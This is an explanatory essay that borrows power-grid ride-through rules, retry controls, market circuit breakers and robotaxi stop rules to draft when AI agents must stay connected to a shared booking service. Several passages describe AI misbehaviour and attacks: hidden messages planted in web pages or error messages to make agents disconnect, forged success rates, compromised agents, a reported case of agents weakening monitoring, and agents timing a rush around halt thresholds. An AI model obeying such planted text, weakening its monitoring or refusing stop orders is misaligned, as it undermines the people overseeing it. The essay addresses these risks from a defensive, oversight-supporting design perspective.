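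The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016) uses an envelope for voltage, with a curve that sets a lower limit on the actual voltage before, during and after a fault. The 2026 draft uses both methods for changes in frequency, requiring solar and wind plants to meet each rate limit and also survive specified sequences of changes. Using both is also the safest choice for agents, because separate limits cover events that nobody anticipated and a specified sequence gives testers a definite test to run.

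### Draft limits for the booking service

The following limits for the invented train-booking service are an illustration, and nobody has tested them.

| Requests that succeeded in the last 30 seconds | What an agent must or may do | When it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Works normally | The disturbance rule gives no reason to leave |
| 50% to just below 95% | Must stay, at a reduced rate | After 10 minutes in any hour |
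| Below 50% | May pause, but must keep its state | After 2 minutes in any 10 |

An agent "leaves" when it abandons unfinished work because of the disturbance. An agent that has finished its job can go at any time. An agent "keeps its state" when it remembers how far each booking has got, including any seat on hold. The limits apply to each agent separately, so a company with 400 agents cannot withdraw 200 and claim to have stayed.

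A request succeeds if the service gives a valid answer within five seconds. "Sold out" is a valid answer, and requests that the agent got wrong don't count. The service measures the success rate at the point where requests enter its system and publishes it every five seconds with the time of measurement.

Retries of the same request count once, because otherwise a few agents could distort the published success rate. Suppose 20 agents each retry once a second because of one corrupted timetable entry. In 30 seconds they add 600 failures to about 490 successful requests from everyone else, and the rate falls to 45% even though the service works normally for 98% of its users.

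Time with the rate below 50% also counts as time below 95%. An agent may not leave because of the number of dips alone, but it may leave once the rate has been below 95% for a total of 30 minutes in a day. These limits never require an agent to leave. Every agent must also be able to survive a specified event in which the service fails completely for 90 seconds, works at 60% for five minutes and then recovers. Because of the 30-second window, this event would use about 100 of the 120 seconds allowed below 50%, and about seven of the ten minutes allowed below 95%.

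### How to derive each number

The 30-second window has to be long enough that brief interruptions don't trigger a reaction. About 500 requests normally arrive in 30 seconds, so random variation moves the measured rate by only about one percentage point when the true rate is 95%. If the service normally completes 99% of requests, a complete outage of one second lowers the measured rate to just under 96%, and nobody has to react. With a three-second window, the same outage would lower it to 66%. A five-minute window would be too slow, because the measured rate would take about two and a half minutes to fall below 50% in a complete outage.

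The 95% threshold has to be low enough to avoid false alarms and high enough that agents slow down before they overload the service. A normal success rate of 99% would almost never fall to 95% by chance. By the earlier retry formula, agents that retry up to three times would fill the service's capacity of 1,500 requests a minute when about a third of requests fail. Any threshold between roughly 70% and 98% would therefore separate normal variation from overload, and 95% leaves a margin in case the service has also lost capacity.

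The 50% line depends on when agents can no longer do useful work. If a booking needs four successful requests and an agent may retry each one three times, it completes about 77% of its bookings when half of all requests succeed. When only 30% succeed, it completes a third. Agents that pause at that point give up little, and they spare the service requests that would mostly fail. In the example from the opening, where the service rejected half of all requests for 30 seconds, the measured rate would only just reach the 50% line. Some agents might pause for a moment, but none could leave.

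The ten-minute limit follows from ENTSO-E's principle. Suppose that, according to the service's records, its staff repair nine out of ten partial failures within eight minutes, and agent companies report that customers will wait up to 15 minutes. A ten-minute limit satisfies both. If repairs usually took 20 minutes, no limit would satisfy both, and the service would have to speed up its repairs before it could reasonably ask agents to wait. Even with a ten-minute limit, the service would have to extend seat holds during a disturbance, because a hold lasts only ten minutes and an agent could otherwise lose its seat by obeying the rule.

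The two-minute limit depends on how quickly the service can switch to backup computers. If switching takes 90 seconds, the limit leaves half a minute to spare. The 30-second window doesn't use up this margin, because it delays the start and end of a complete outage by about the same amount. Agents that have saved their state can wait two minutes with little harm, except when a customer's train is about to depart.

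A real operator would need evidence for each of these inputs. It should take the repair times from its own records and ask agent companies what their agents can tolerate, as NERC asked manufacturers about hardware limits before fixing its frequency limits. The operator should also avoid letting all agents leave at the same instant. For small generators, the 2016 European regulation lets grid operators allow disconnection at randomized frequencies, ideally spread evenly above a threshold. Each booking agent could similarly pick a random departure time between 10 and 15 minutes.

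### When agents see the service differently

An agent's failure rate can differ from the service's because agents reach the booking service through different networks, proxies and resellers. If an agent's own connection fails, all its requests fail, even while the service reports completing 99% of requests. Small samples also mislead agents. HiveMind's circuit breaker opens when half of the last 20 requests have failed. If the service completes 60% of requests, a level at which agents must stay connected, about a quarter of such breakers would meet that condition at any moment by chance alone.

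An online service can solve part of this problem more easily than a grid can, because it can send agents the success rate measured at its own entrance. But an average can hide a local failure. If a route that carries a fifth of the traffic fails completely, the service still reports about 80%, so agents on that route must stay connected and work at a reduced rate even though they can't get anything done. PRC-029-1 avoids a similar mistake by using the lowest voltage among the wires instead of their average. The service could publish a success rate for each route for the agents on it to follow, but these rates would be less precise. With 100 requests in 30 seconds, random variation near the 50% line is about five percentage points, compared with two for the whole service.

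The published rate can also arrive late, as the status report did in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, or not at all. Agents should therefore ignore a rate that is more than, say, a minute old and use the combined results of all their company's agents instead. A company with only a few agents would have too few results for this and would need an independent monitor.

### When a model judges by reasoning

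A language model with no fixed threshold may disconnect because an error message looks alarming, even when the success rate is 97%. NERC faced a milder version of this problem with inverters, whose manufacturers use many different control designs. It concluded that requiring plants to ride through defined disturbances was simpler than restricting the designs.

A rule for agents can do the same by judging whether an agent stayed, whatever its reasons. The company can then enforce the limits in the ordinary code around the model. The model may output a request to leave, but the code checks the published rate and the elapsed time before allowing it. Instructions in the prompt are a weaker safeguard, since a model could misinterpret "may leave" as advice to leave. The rule also has to define staying by something the service can observe, such as the requests an agent sends. Otherwise an agent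 could comply by holding a connection open and doing nothing.

If the decision is made in code, it will sometimes be wrong when the model is right. If the service answers 99% of requests promptly but charges customers twice, the success rate will look normal, while a model that reads the receipts may detect the double charges. The agent should then stop paying, so the rule needs grounds for stopping that don't depend on the success rate. Those grounds must be narrow and, where possible, checkable by code. Otherwise, a cautious model will apply them to almost any disturbance.

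### When the data are false

Longer windows protect against brief measurement errors, but not against someone who publishes a false rate. An attacker who forged a rate of 20% would allow all 1,000 agents to pause at once and leave two minutes later. A digital signature on each published rate would make forgery harder, but would not help if the attacker controlled the system that produces the rate.

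A second source would guard against a false published rate. The draft could let a company's agents pause or leave only if both the published success rate and the combined rate from the company's own agents are below 50%. The largest company's 400 agents send about 200 requests in 30 seconds, enough to tell a 20% success rate from 99% with near certainty. If the sources disagree, agents would stay connected but send fewer requests. This would sometimes keep an agent waiting for a service it cannot reach, but in most cases that does less harm than a mass departure caused by one false number.

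The second source also guards against inflated rates, which the service has a reason to publish because it benefits when agents stay connected. If the service keeps publishing 96% while several companies measure 40%, those companies need a way to challenge its figure, and an independent monitor could settle the dispute.

Attackers can target the model's reasoning instead of the measurement. A web page or an error message might contain a hidden message telling agents that the service is compromised and they must disconnect immediately. Code that looks only at the measured rates would ignore it. But the message might be true, and an agent should not send card details to a service that criminals have taken over. The agent could suspend payments but keep its place in the booking while it checks the warning through a separate channel.

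## How to specify conduct during a disturbance and the return to normal

An agent that obeys every limit on disconnecting can still make a disturbance worse. It may stay connected but do no work, or return at the same moment as all the other agents. Requirement R2 of PRC-029-1 addresses both problems for solar, wind and battery plants by specifying what a plant must supply during a voltage disturbance and how it must recover.

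### What a connected plant must supply

In the mandatory region of the voltage table, NERC requires a plant to supply as much current as it can to support the voltage. By default, the plant prioritizes reactive power, which holds up voltage but delivers no net energy, over the real power that its owner sells. The grid operator can reverse that priority.

If a plant blocks its current to avoid tripping while the voltage is in the permissive region (below 0.10 per unit), it must restart within five cycles, about 83 milliseconds, of the voltage returning to the mandatory or continuous region. The plants that paused during the Blue Cut fire took about two minutes to return to full output.

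Once the voltage is back in the continuous region, the plant has one second to restore its real power, unless the grid operator sets a different time or a lower power level. The plant must also not push the voltage above the high-voltage limits during recovery. This can happen if a plant that has been supporting a low voltage reduces its support too late, and the overshoot could make other equipment disconnect.

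The default priority is especially relevant to AI agents. During a disturbance, the plant supplies what the grid lacks, even if its owner earns nothing from it.

### How fast to return

A quick return suits generators because consumption recovers almost as soon as a fault clears, and any power that plants withhold then causes a shortfall. A data center that stays off the grid causes a surplus instead, so it should also return quickly after a brief fault.

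The Texas rule, NOGRR 282, requires this, normally within two seconds of the voltage recovering. ERCOT gives less time to a site that moves its load to batteries during a voltage dip below 0.8 per unit. The site must begin to return within a quarter of a second and reach 90% of its earlier consumption within half a second. Each device may transfer only once per disturbance.

The rule also limits the current a site draws while the voltage is low. The current may rise to 150% of the site's normal maximum for at most half a second. Many power supplies keep their power constant, so they draw more current as voltage falls (125% of the usual amount at 80% of nominal voltage). This pulls the voltage down further, much as a retry storm adds load to a service that is already overloaded.

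ERCOT originally proposed a recovery time of one second. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) explains that two seconds gave slightly better frequency in its studies, and that developers doubted they could recover in one. In simulations of a smaller grid, faster recovery worked better. EirGrid and SONI's *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025) simulates a severe fault on the grid that the two companies operate in Ireland and Northern Ireland, with data centers consuming 800 MW. If the data centers did not ride through the fault, automatic defenses would disconnect 747 MW of wind power to limit the rise in frequency. If the data centers returned within one second, the defenses would disconnect 401 MW, and if they returned within half a second, only 36 MW. An imbalance changes the frequency of a small grid faster, so each system needs its own studies.

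Load can also return too fast. ESIG (2026) recommends a quick return by default but a slower one where the grid is weak, because a sudden load can destabilize voltage that has just recovered. Alberta's draft requirement sets the return time at one second, adjustable to ten. Denmark's grid operator requires 80% of the load back within 5 seconds, 90% within 20 and 95% within 30.

The length of the absence matters even more. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator and local utilities, would require large loads to recover to 90% within three seconds after a fault. But a load returning after an outage could add no more than 20 MW a minute, averaged over ten minutes. The generators that served the load are still running a few seconds after a fault, but after an hour operators have turned them down, and a sudden return would be a new disturbance.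 Slides from a NERC conference (2026) show a backup-power manufacturer making the same distinction, with a quick return after short interruptions and the traditional gradual return after long ones.

Henry also warns against consumption rising too quickly, but NOGRR 282 sets no limit on how fast a load may return. The Californian proposal limits each site to 200 MW in any ten minutes, but does not limit the combined return of all sites. The 1,500 MW that left the Virginia grid in July 2024 was spread over 60 connection points, an average of 25 MW each. Sites of that size could all return at the same instant without breaking the Californian limit.

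These duties translate into four clauses for AI agents. The first sets a minimum useful service, which corresponds to the duty to supply current. The second caps extra demand, which corresponds to the limit on drawing current. The third limits the use of backups, following the Texas restriction on transfers, and the second wave of disconnections that PJM reported in July 2026 is another reason to include it. The fourth staggers the agents' return so that their recovery doesn't cause another disturbance.

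### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Retries are the most obvious source of extra demand. With exponential backoff and random delay, an agent whose request fails sets an upper limit on its wait, say one second, and waits a random time below it. After each further failure it doubles the limit, to two, four and then eight seconds, until it runs out of attempts. If 1,000 agents fail together and all wait for the same fixed times, their fourth retries arrive at the same instant. With random waits, those retries arrive at no more than about 125 a second, which is still five times what the booking service can handle. Backoff also does not reduce the number of retries an agent may make.

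A retry budget limits the number of retries. The sender, or a proxy in front of the service, counts first attempts and retries over the last 60 seconds. It allows another retry only if retries would stay within, say, 10% of first attempts. A thousand first attempts a minute can then produce at most 1,100 requests. An agent that sends one request a minute would get only one retry every ten minutes, so a company should pool the budget across its agents.

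A client-side circuit breaker, such as HiveMind's, can block first attempts as well as retries. Once too many requests have failed, it rejects all new requests for a set time without sending them to the service, then sends a single trial request. Breakers that start rejecting requests at the same time also send their trial requests at the same time, so the length of the rejection period should be partly random.

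### Switching retries off during an overload

Retrying works well after a brief error but not during a lasting overload. *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller meant to distinguish the two. It measures the failure rate at regular intervals. If the rate stays above a threshold for long enough, the controller turns retries off but lets first attempts through. When the rate has stayed below the threshold for long enough, it turns retries back on, gradually in one version.

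Their mathematical model shows why retries achieve so little in an overload. If each request gets up to k attempts, and each attempt fails with probability p, then

p^k = 1 − capacity / new requests

The left side is the share of requests that fail every attempt, and the right side does not depend on k. Suppose 2,000 new requests a minute reach a service that can handle 1,500. A quarter must fail, however often the clients try. If clients try each request once, the service receives 2,000 requests a minute. If they try up to four times, 71% of attempts fail and the service receives about 5,100 requests a minute. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that rejecting a request takes no capacity.

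Tavori and colleagues tested the RetryGuard controller against three of Amazon's own retry policies on Amazon's cloud, using a program that writes to a database. The program could expand almost instantly when traffic surged, but in an earlier test the database had taken nearly 20 minutes to catch up.

| Retry policy | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Relative bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy (the default) | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.29 |
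| Standard (exponential backoff with random delay) | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.29 |
| Adaptive (limits the retry rate) | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.67 |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.00 |

The default policy cost ten times as much as RetryGuard and got no more requests through. In a second test, on an application of four linked services, the controller turned retries off after the failure rate had stayed above 20% for 30 seconds. The application peaked at 209 running copies of its services instead of 616, and rejections fell from 5% to 4%.

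The controller has to react slowly enough to ignore brief errors. Making it react faster raised rejections under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%, presumably because it blocked retries that would have worked.

### What happens to the requests caught in the overload

Turning retries off lets the service recover, but it can leave waiting customers unserved. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured this loss on a server running language models. They sent it requests at 60% of its capacity for two minutes, 270% for 107 seconds, and 60% again for twelve minutes. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times, each time after a random wait of at most three seconds.

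All three tested models recovered within the 12 minutes without retries, but none did with them. Retries turned each request into four, raising the load from 60% to 240%, and no request sent after the surge received an answer within the 14 minutes allowed.

Service still did not recover when the server stopped working on requests whose clients had given up, although between 12% and 38% of the later requests now received answers. Each retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long, so the server typically started on it less than half a second before the client gave up again. On the model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, 79–85% of the prompt-processing work went into requests that the server then dropped.

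Two other controls, a 10% retry budget and coalescing, restored service on all three models. In coalescing, a proxy recognizes a retry and attaches it to the work already under way for the same request. On the traced model, 51–54% of the requests from the surge were answered with the retry budget, about the same as with no control. With coalescing, all of them were answered, though nearly half took more than two minutes.

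Coalescing failed when the server dropped abandoned work immediately, because a retry then had nothing to attach to. Waiting ten seconds before dropping the work solved this. With immediate cancellation, the budget answered 99% of later requests within two minutes, compared with 89% for coalescing with the ten-second delay. An agent in the middle of a long task therefore gains from coalescing, while one with no use for a late answer does better with a budget.

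Coalescing works only if a retry carries the same identifier as the original request. OpenAI's standard Python client did not send an identifier by default when Zhang and Wang tested it. At a booking service, an identifier would also help prevent a retry from buying a second seat.

These results come from artificial prompts, one type of processor and one retry policy. The collapse also depended on the size of the surge. After a surge to 150% of capacity, all three models recovered despite retries, because the surge left less than a minute of queued work, well within the clients' two-minute wait limit.

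### Human answers as a shared backup

People who confirm an agent's decisions are also a backup, and a company cannot add more of them in seconds. Suppose a robotaxi company has 829 cars on the road during a blackout. That many Waymo cars drove in the affected part of San Francisco at some point during the outage, but the rest of this example is invented. Each car asks for confirmation once per five minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer. The company has 40 operators who each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 requests a minute.

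If no car had to wait for an operator, the fleet of 829 would send about 151 requests a minute. The operators can answer only 80, so the queue grows until enough cars are stuck in it to slow new requests to that rate. Each car then sends a request every 829/80 = 10.4 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for the other 5.4. At any moment, about 430 cars are stationary, slightly more than half the fleet.

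To keep up, the company would need at least 76 operators. The existing 40 could just manage if each car asked only once per ten minutes of driving, which would bring the fleet's total to 79 requests a minute. Requests arrive irregularly, so in practice the company would need more operators than this or longer gaps between requests. The shortage would not be visible in normal operation, because if a car usually asks once an hour, only about seven of the 40 operators are busy at a time.

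The queue also outlasts the blackout. The 430 requests still open when the traffic lights come back on would take more than five minutes to clear, so cars should withdraw those that no longer matter. A rule could also forbid a car from sending a request when the expected wait exceeds two minutes, which here means 160 requests are already open. The car would then need a fallback that requires no human, such as parking out of traffic before it reaches the next dark intersection.

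### Draft clauses for the booking service

These clauses add to the draft limits for the invented booking service, and nobody has tested them either. "Success rate" means the rate the service publishes, and an agent's normal rate is one request a minute.

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Minimum useful service | While the success rate is from 50% to just below 95%, an agent pays for or releases any seat it holds before it starts a new booking. If it has work to do, it sends requests at no less than half its normal rate. |
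| Cap on extra demand | At a success rate of 95% or more, a company's retries may add 10% to its requests. Below 95%, an agent's requests, including retries, may not exceed its normal rate multiplied by the success rate. Every retry carries the original identifier. |
| Limit on backups | A company may move at most 30% of its normal requests to the rival service, and each agent may switch once per disturbance. An agent may ask a human only if it can expect an answer within two minutes. |
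| Staggered return | An agent that has paused or switched waits until the success rate has been at least 95% for a minute. It then restarts at a random time in the next four minutes, at half its normal rate. No agent may raise its rate by more than 10% of normal per minute. |

While an agent provides only the minimum useful service, its owner still pays to run it, although it achieves less than usual. A customer may also lose a seat, because an agent that cannot decide whether to pay must release the seat instead of keeping it until the hold expires. The benefit is that released seats go back on sale to other customers who need them.

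The cap slows agents down. Suppose a fault cuts the service's capacity to 600 requests a minute. Without the cap, the agents send at least 1,000 requests a minute, and at most 60% succeed. With it, they settle at about 775, and 77.5% succeed. A booking that needs four successful requests takes about 6.7 minutes instead of four. An agent that ignored the cap would finish sooner but delay the others. But the cap also benefits the agents that obey it. Agents may pause when the success rate falls below 50%, and with the cap this happens only if capacity drops below 250 requests a minute, rather than 500.

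The limit on backups makes some customers wait when a single agent could have switched safely. The limit is 30% because the rival can handle 300 extra requests a minute, and all the agents together normally send 1,000. The largest company could move 120 of its 400 requests a minute, and could pay the rival to reserve capacity if it wanted to move more. The limit on questions means either more staff or more unfinished bookings, since an agent that may not ask has to release the seat and tell its customer that the purchase did not go through.

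A staggered return delays the average agent by three minutes, and the agent then takes another five minutes to reach full speed. If all 1,000 agents instead returned as soon as they saw a good success rate, their requests would arrive almost together. The service could answer only about 125 of them within the five-second limit for success. The published success rate would fall below 50%, and the agents would pause again.

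The four-minute window is based on the service's spare capacity of 500 requests a minute. At that rate, the service needs at least two minutes to handle one waiting request from each agent. After a long outage, four minutes may be too short, because cloud services release computers that nobody is using. The database that Tavori and colleagues tested releases capacity only after more than 15 minutes of low use, but it took nearly 20 minutes to adjust to a surge. The service should therefore publish a longer window when agents have been away for a long time. With a 20-minute window, the average agent would wait 11 minutes before restarting.

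## When an agent must stop and when it may leave

A duty to stay connected would be dangerous if it had no exceptions. If a cable inside a solar plant short-circuits, for example, the plant feeds the fault for as long as it stays on the grid. Requirement R1 of PRC-029-1 therefore lets a plant disconnect in four situations even when the voltage is in the must-stay zone.

### The exceptions in PRC-029-1

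A plant may disconnect if that is necessary to clear a fault. Disconnecting protects people and equipment near the short circuit. It also helps the grid, because the voltage nearby stays low until the fault is cleared.

A plant may also disconnect to protect older equipment when the voltage goes beyond an accepted hardware limit. NERC restricts this exception to limits that only new hardware could remove, so an owner cannot use it to excuse a bad setting.

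Another exception covers a jump of more than 25 degrees in the voltage wave, but only if a switching operation caused it rather than a fault. When a grid company opens or closes a line, power takes a different route and the wave at a plant can shift suddenly. The inverter is then briefly out of step with the grid, which can drive a damaging surge of current through its electronics. Jumps caused by faults are presumably excluded because faults are the main thing a plant has to ride through. An exception for them would have excused many of the trips during the Blue Cut fire.

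The last exception protects transformers. The magnetic field in a transformer's core depends on voltage divided by frequency, and if this ratio is too high, the field spreads into other metal parts and overheats them. A plant may disconnect if the ratio exceeds 1.1 per unit for more than 45 seconds or 1.18 per unit for more than 2 seconds. For example, if the voltage is 1.08 per unit and the frequency is 58.2 hertz (0.97 per unit), the voltage limits alone would require the plant to stay connected for 30 minutes, and the frequency limits alone for 299 seconds. But the ratio is 1.11, so the plant may leave after 45 seconds. The 1.18 threshold seems to have no effect, because the other limits already let a plant leave sooner whenever the ratio is that high.

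An outsider can check all four conditions. To use the phase-jump exception, an owner must keep recordings of the jump and a document from a grid company or planning body confirming that a switching event occurred. No exception covers a plant whose owner was worried or would have lost money.

By the same reasoning, a booking agent may leave if it is causing the trouble, for instance by sending corrupted requests. It may also leave if its login expires and cannot be renewed, or if the service changes its interface without notice. A combination of problems can also justify leaving, such as slow answers and short seat holds, even if the agent could tolerate each one separately.

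### An order of priority

A plant's exceptions rarely conflict, because they all permit the same action. An agent can face an order, a danger and a duty that require different actions, so it needs to know which comes first. The following order is a proposal that nobody has tested:

1. Obey an authorized human order to stop.
2. Isolate an agent that an attacker has compromised.
3. Prevent serious physical harm.
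4. Stay connected within the limits.
5. Serve the owner's convenience, including lower costs.

Stop orders come first because they are meant to correct for an agent's failed judgment. If preventing harm ranked higher, an agent could refuse any stop order by predicting that stopping would hurt someone, and an agent that misunderstands its situation will probably misjudge the harm too. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, which is another reason to rank stop orders above any duty to persist.

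Grid rules are less strict. Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires a power plant's operator to follow the grid operator's instructions unless they are physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. But on the grid, a person decides whether to refuse. An agent should not be able to refuse an order to stop, though it should be able to warn that stopping looks dangerous, and it should stop in the least harmful way the order allows.

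A stop order also has to reach everything the agent has started. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large groups of agents, would let authorized overseers stop a single action or a whole agent. The proposed system would track work the agent has delegated and include a procedure for resuming safely if the stop proves unwarranted. Some automated systems could also issue stops, because people may react too slowly. An automated stop should have the top rank only if a person set its limits in advance and can reverse it.

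Isolation ranks above preventing harm because an attacker who controls an agent can make it report any emergency that would keep it connected. This is the most questionable part of the order, since cutting off a compromised agent that runs a hospital's ventilation could hurt patients. The ranking is acceptable only if a simpler controller or a person can take over at once, and a company that cannot arrange this should not give an agent the job.

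Preventing physical harm takes priority over the duty to stay, but this exception has to be as narrow as the other grounds for stopping. Preventing harm can also require an agent to stay, for example if it dispatches ambulances. The exception doesn't cover financial losses, though large ones fall in the may-leave zone. An agent that detects double charges can stop paying without abandoning its booking.

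The owner's convenience comes last because, as in the earlier incentive example, leaving can cost the group more than it saves the owner.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a robotaxi company orders all 500 of its cars on the road to stop. If they all brake in their lanes, they will cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan. If each car instead takes three minutes to reach a place out of traffic, they will drive for another 25 hours in total. That is fine if the company has lost its customer service line, but not if it has just found that the cars fail to detect pedestrians. The cars have no way to detect which problem prompted the order, so the order has to specify how to stop. The company should have at least two commands, one to stop at the nearest safe place and one to stop immediately, and anyone who sends the second to a whole fleet should have to confirm it with a colleague.

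It is harder to decide what an agent should do when it cannot tell whether it is compromised. Suppose one of 1,000 agents is compromised, and each agent checks itself with a test that has a 1% false alarm rate. About ten healthy agents will suspect themselves, and the compromised agent may or may not. If strange errors during a disturbance raise the false alarm rate to 20%, about 200 healthy agents will suspect themselves. If agents could leave whenever they suspected themselves, an attacker could empty the service just by making them doubt themselves.

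An agent that suspects it has been compromised should therefore give up its dangerous powers but stay in the system. It suspends payments, stops giving instructions to other agents and asks for an outside check, such as a comparison of its software and recent actions with the company's records. The company or the service then decides whether to isolate it. A compromised agent may never report any doubt, so the company and the service also need ways to detect a compromise without the agent's help.

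The order of priority also has a loophole, because the owner's convenience ranks last but the owner's staff can issue stop orders, which rank first. A company that finds a disturbance expensive could avoid its duty to stay by ordering all its agents to stop. The agents should still obey, because an agent that questions its owner's motives for a stop is more dangerous than a company that breaks a rule. The company should have to justify the order afterwards with evidence, as plant owners do when they claim the phase-jump exception. If it has no valid ground, the stop counts as early withdrawal by the company.

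### Separate withdrawals and a halt for everyone

A system-wide halt is a pause that the operator of a shared system imposes on all participants. The US flash crash of 6 May 2010 allows a comparison between a halt and participants withdrawing separately, because both happened within minutes of each other. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US regulators the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

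At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few traders wanted to keep the contracts.

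At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The regulators thought the halt had given traders time to reassess, though one event is not enough to prove that it caused the recovery.

Individual shares fared worse. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically after the sharp price moves so staff could check their data and risks. Some market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, also widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrew. More than 20,000 trades were then made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal might matter little, but that a crisis could develop if many withdrew at once.

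Separate withdrawals leave the remaining traders in an emptier market. During a halt nobody can trade at a bad price, and everyone returns together.

Some of the absurd prices came from market makers that had technically stayed in the market. They had to offer prices continuously, but no rule limited how bad those prices could be, so they posted "stub quotes" at which they never expected to trade. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that generally required market makers to quote within 8% of the best available price for the larger shares and within 30% for most others. An agent that keeps a connection open without working is much like a market maker posting stub quotes, so the draft for the booking service includes a minimum useful service.

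The regulators also added halts. From June 2010, a share in the S&P 500 stopped trading for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. Shares cannot trade outside a band around their recent average price, and a pause follows only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The market-wide halt had required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the flash crash did not quite reach. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough to stop trading for 15 minutes.

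Local halts can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, trading was halted 1,278 times in 471 funds and shares, according to an SEC staff research note. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders found it difficult to value funds while some of those shares were halted. They also found it difficult to correct a fund's price while trading in the fund was halted.

### Rushing to act before a halt

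A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins, and that selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. On 27 October 1997, US markets halted for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. When they reopened, the Dow reached the next limit, a 550-point fall, in about 25 minutes, and the markets closed for the day. SEC staff reviewed the day's trading and found signs that the approaching limit had sped up the selling.

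China's experience in January 2016 was more extreme. It introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. On the fourth trading day, it hit the second limit within a couple of minutes of reopening after the first halt. The regulator suspended the system that evening and cited the magnet effect. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the halts don't account for the whole fall.

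The effect isn't inevitable. The US market fell to its 7% limit four times in March 2020 but never reached the 13% limit on the same day. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The wider gap between the US limits may have helped, since China's were only two percentage points apart.

AI agents might rush more than people do, because they can track a published threshold continuously and act on it at once. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold monitoring details from agents to keep agents from exploiting them. That would make a rush harder to time, but agents still need to know when they must stay. An operator could publish the rules on when agents must stay and keep the exact trigger for a halt secret. It is better still to remove the incentive to rush, for example by extending every seat hold for as long as a halt lasts.

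### Tiered halts for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose halts for a controlled market where agents trade with one another. Automatic monitoring would look for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit requests for particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity. Any halt would trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

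Starting with a local response is sensible, because a full pause stops many agents that have done nothing wrong. But the proposal gives no thresholds and does not define "non-essential". The example triggers mostly detect too much activity. In a cascade of withdrawals, activity falls, and higher transaction costs would then drive out more agents. An operator therefore has to identify the kind of problem before choosing a response. A halt that lasts until someone has done this could last a long time, whereas a market halt normally has a fixed length.

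A version for the invented booking service might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One company exceeds its cap on requests | The service slows that company's agents only |
| The success rate stays below 50% for a minute | Agents may pay for or release seats they hold, but not start new bookings |
| The success rate stays below 20% for a minute, or the service is charging customers wrongly | Everything stops for five minutes, and the service extends all seat holds by the same time |

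The middle response frees the seats that halted agents would otherwise keep off sale. Even at half its capacity, the service could process one payment from each of the 1,000 agents in 80 seconds. Agents might rush to reserve seats just before the middle response starts, but the earlier cap on extra demand would limit the rush.

Time during a full halt must not count toward the limits on how long an agent has to stay. The success rate is zero during a full halt, so the earlier draft would have let every agent leave after two minutes, while the service was still halted. A named person could extend the halt, and agents would return at random times after it ended.

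This works because a booking service can freeze its state, unlike a road network, where a halted car still occupies the road. Where a vehicle stops therefore matters as much as the decision to stop.

### Where a driverless car may stop

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. One part, UN Regulation No. 185, is still in its objection period. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July (United Nations, 2026), and it counts as adopted unless enough governments object within six months of being notified.

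A car that cannot continue its trip must reach a mitigated risk condition. A proposal for the official guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the rules specify when a car must do this, but not how or where. The car is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking spot, but it could also stop in its lane.

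The older industry term is "minimal risk condition". *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions the assumption behind it, that a vehicle becomes safer by moving less. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) avoids calling such a stop a "safe condition". It cites Stolte and colleagues, who hold that a stopped car is not in a safe state if the remaining risk is unreasonable.

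The UN rules require manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needs to reach. SAE International, an engineering society, pointed out in an April comment listed by GlobalAutoRegs that the text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic during the maneuver. SAE added that the text does not define an unsafe place. In another comment, SAE said that cars must at least aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the conditions they were designed for. So a car could fall short of that aim without its manufacturer having to report it as a failed fallback.

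In July the group drafting the guidance removed provisions about the chosen stop location. It agreed to revisit, in the next phase, cases where that location may have contributed to a collision. That work may not cover a jam without a collision. A rule for agents should count a stop as a failure if the agent keeps blocking something others need, whether a traffic lane or a seat.

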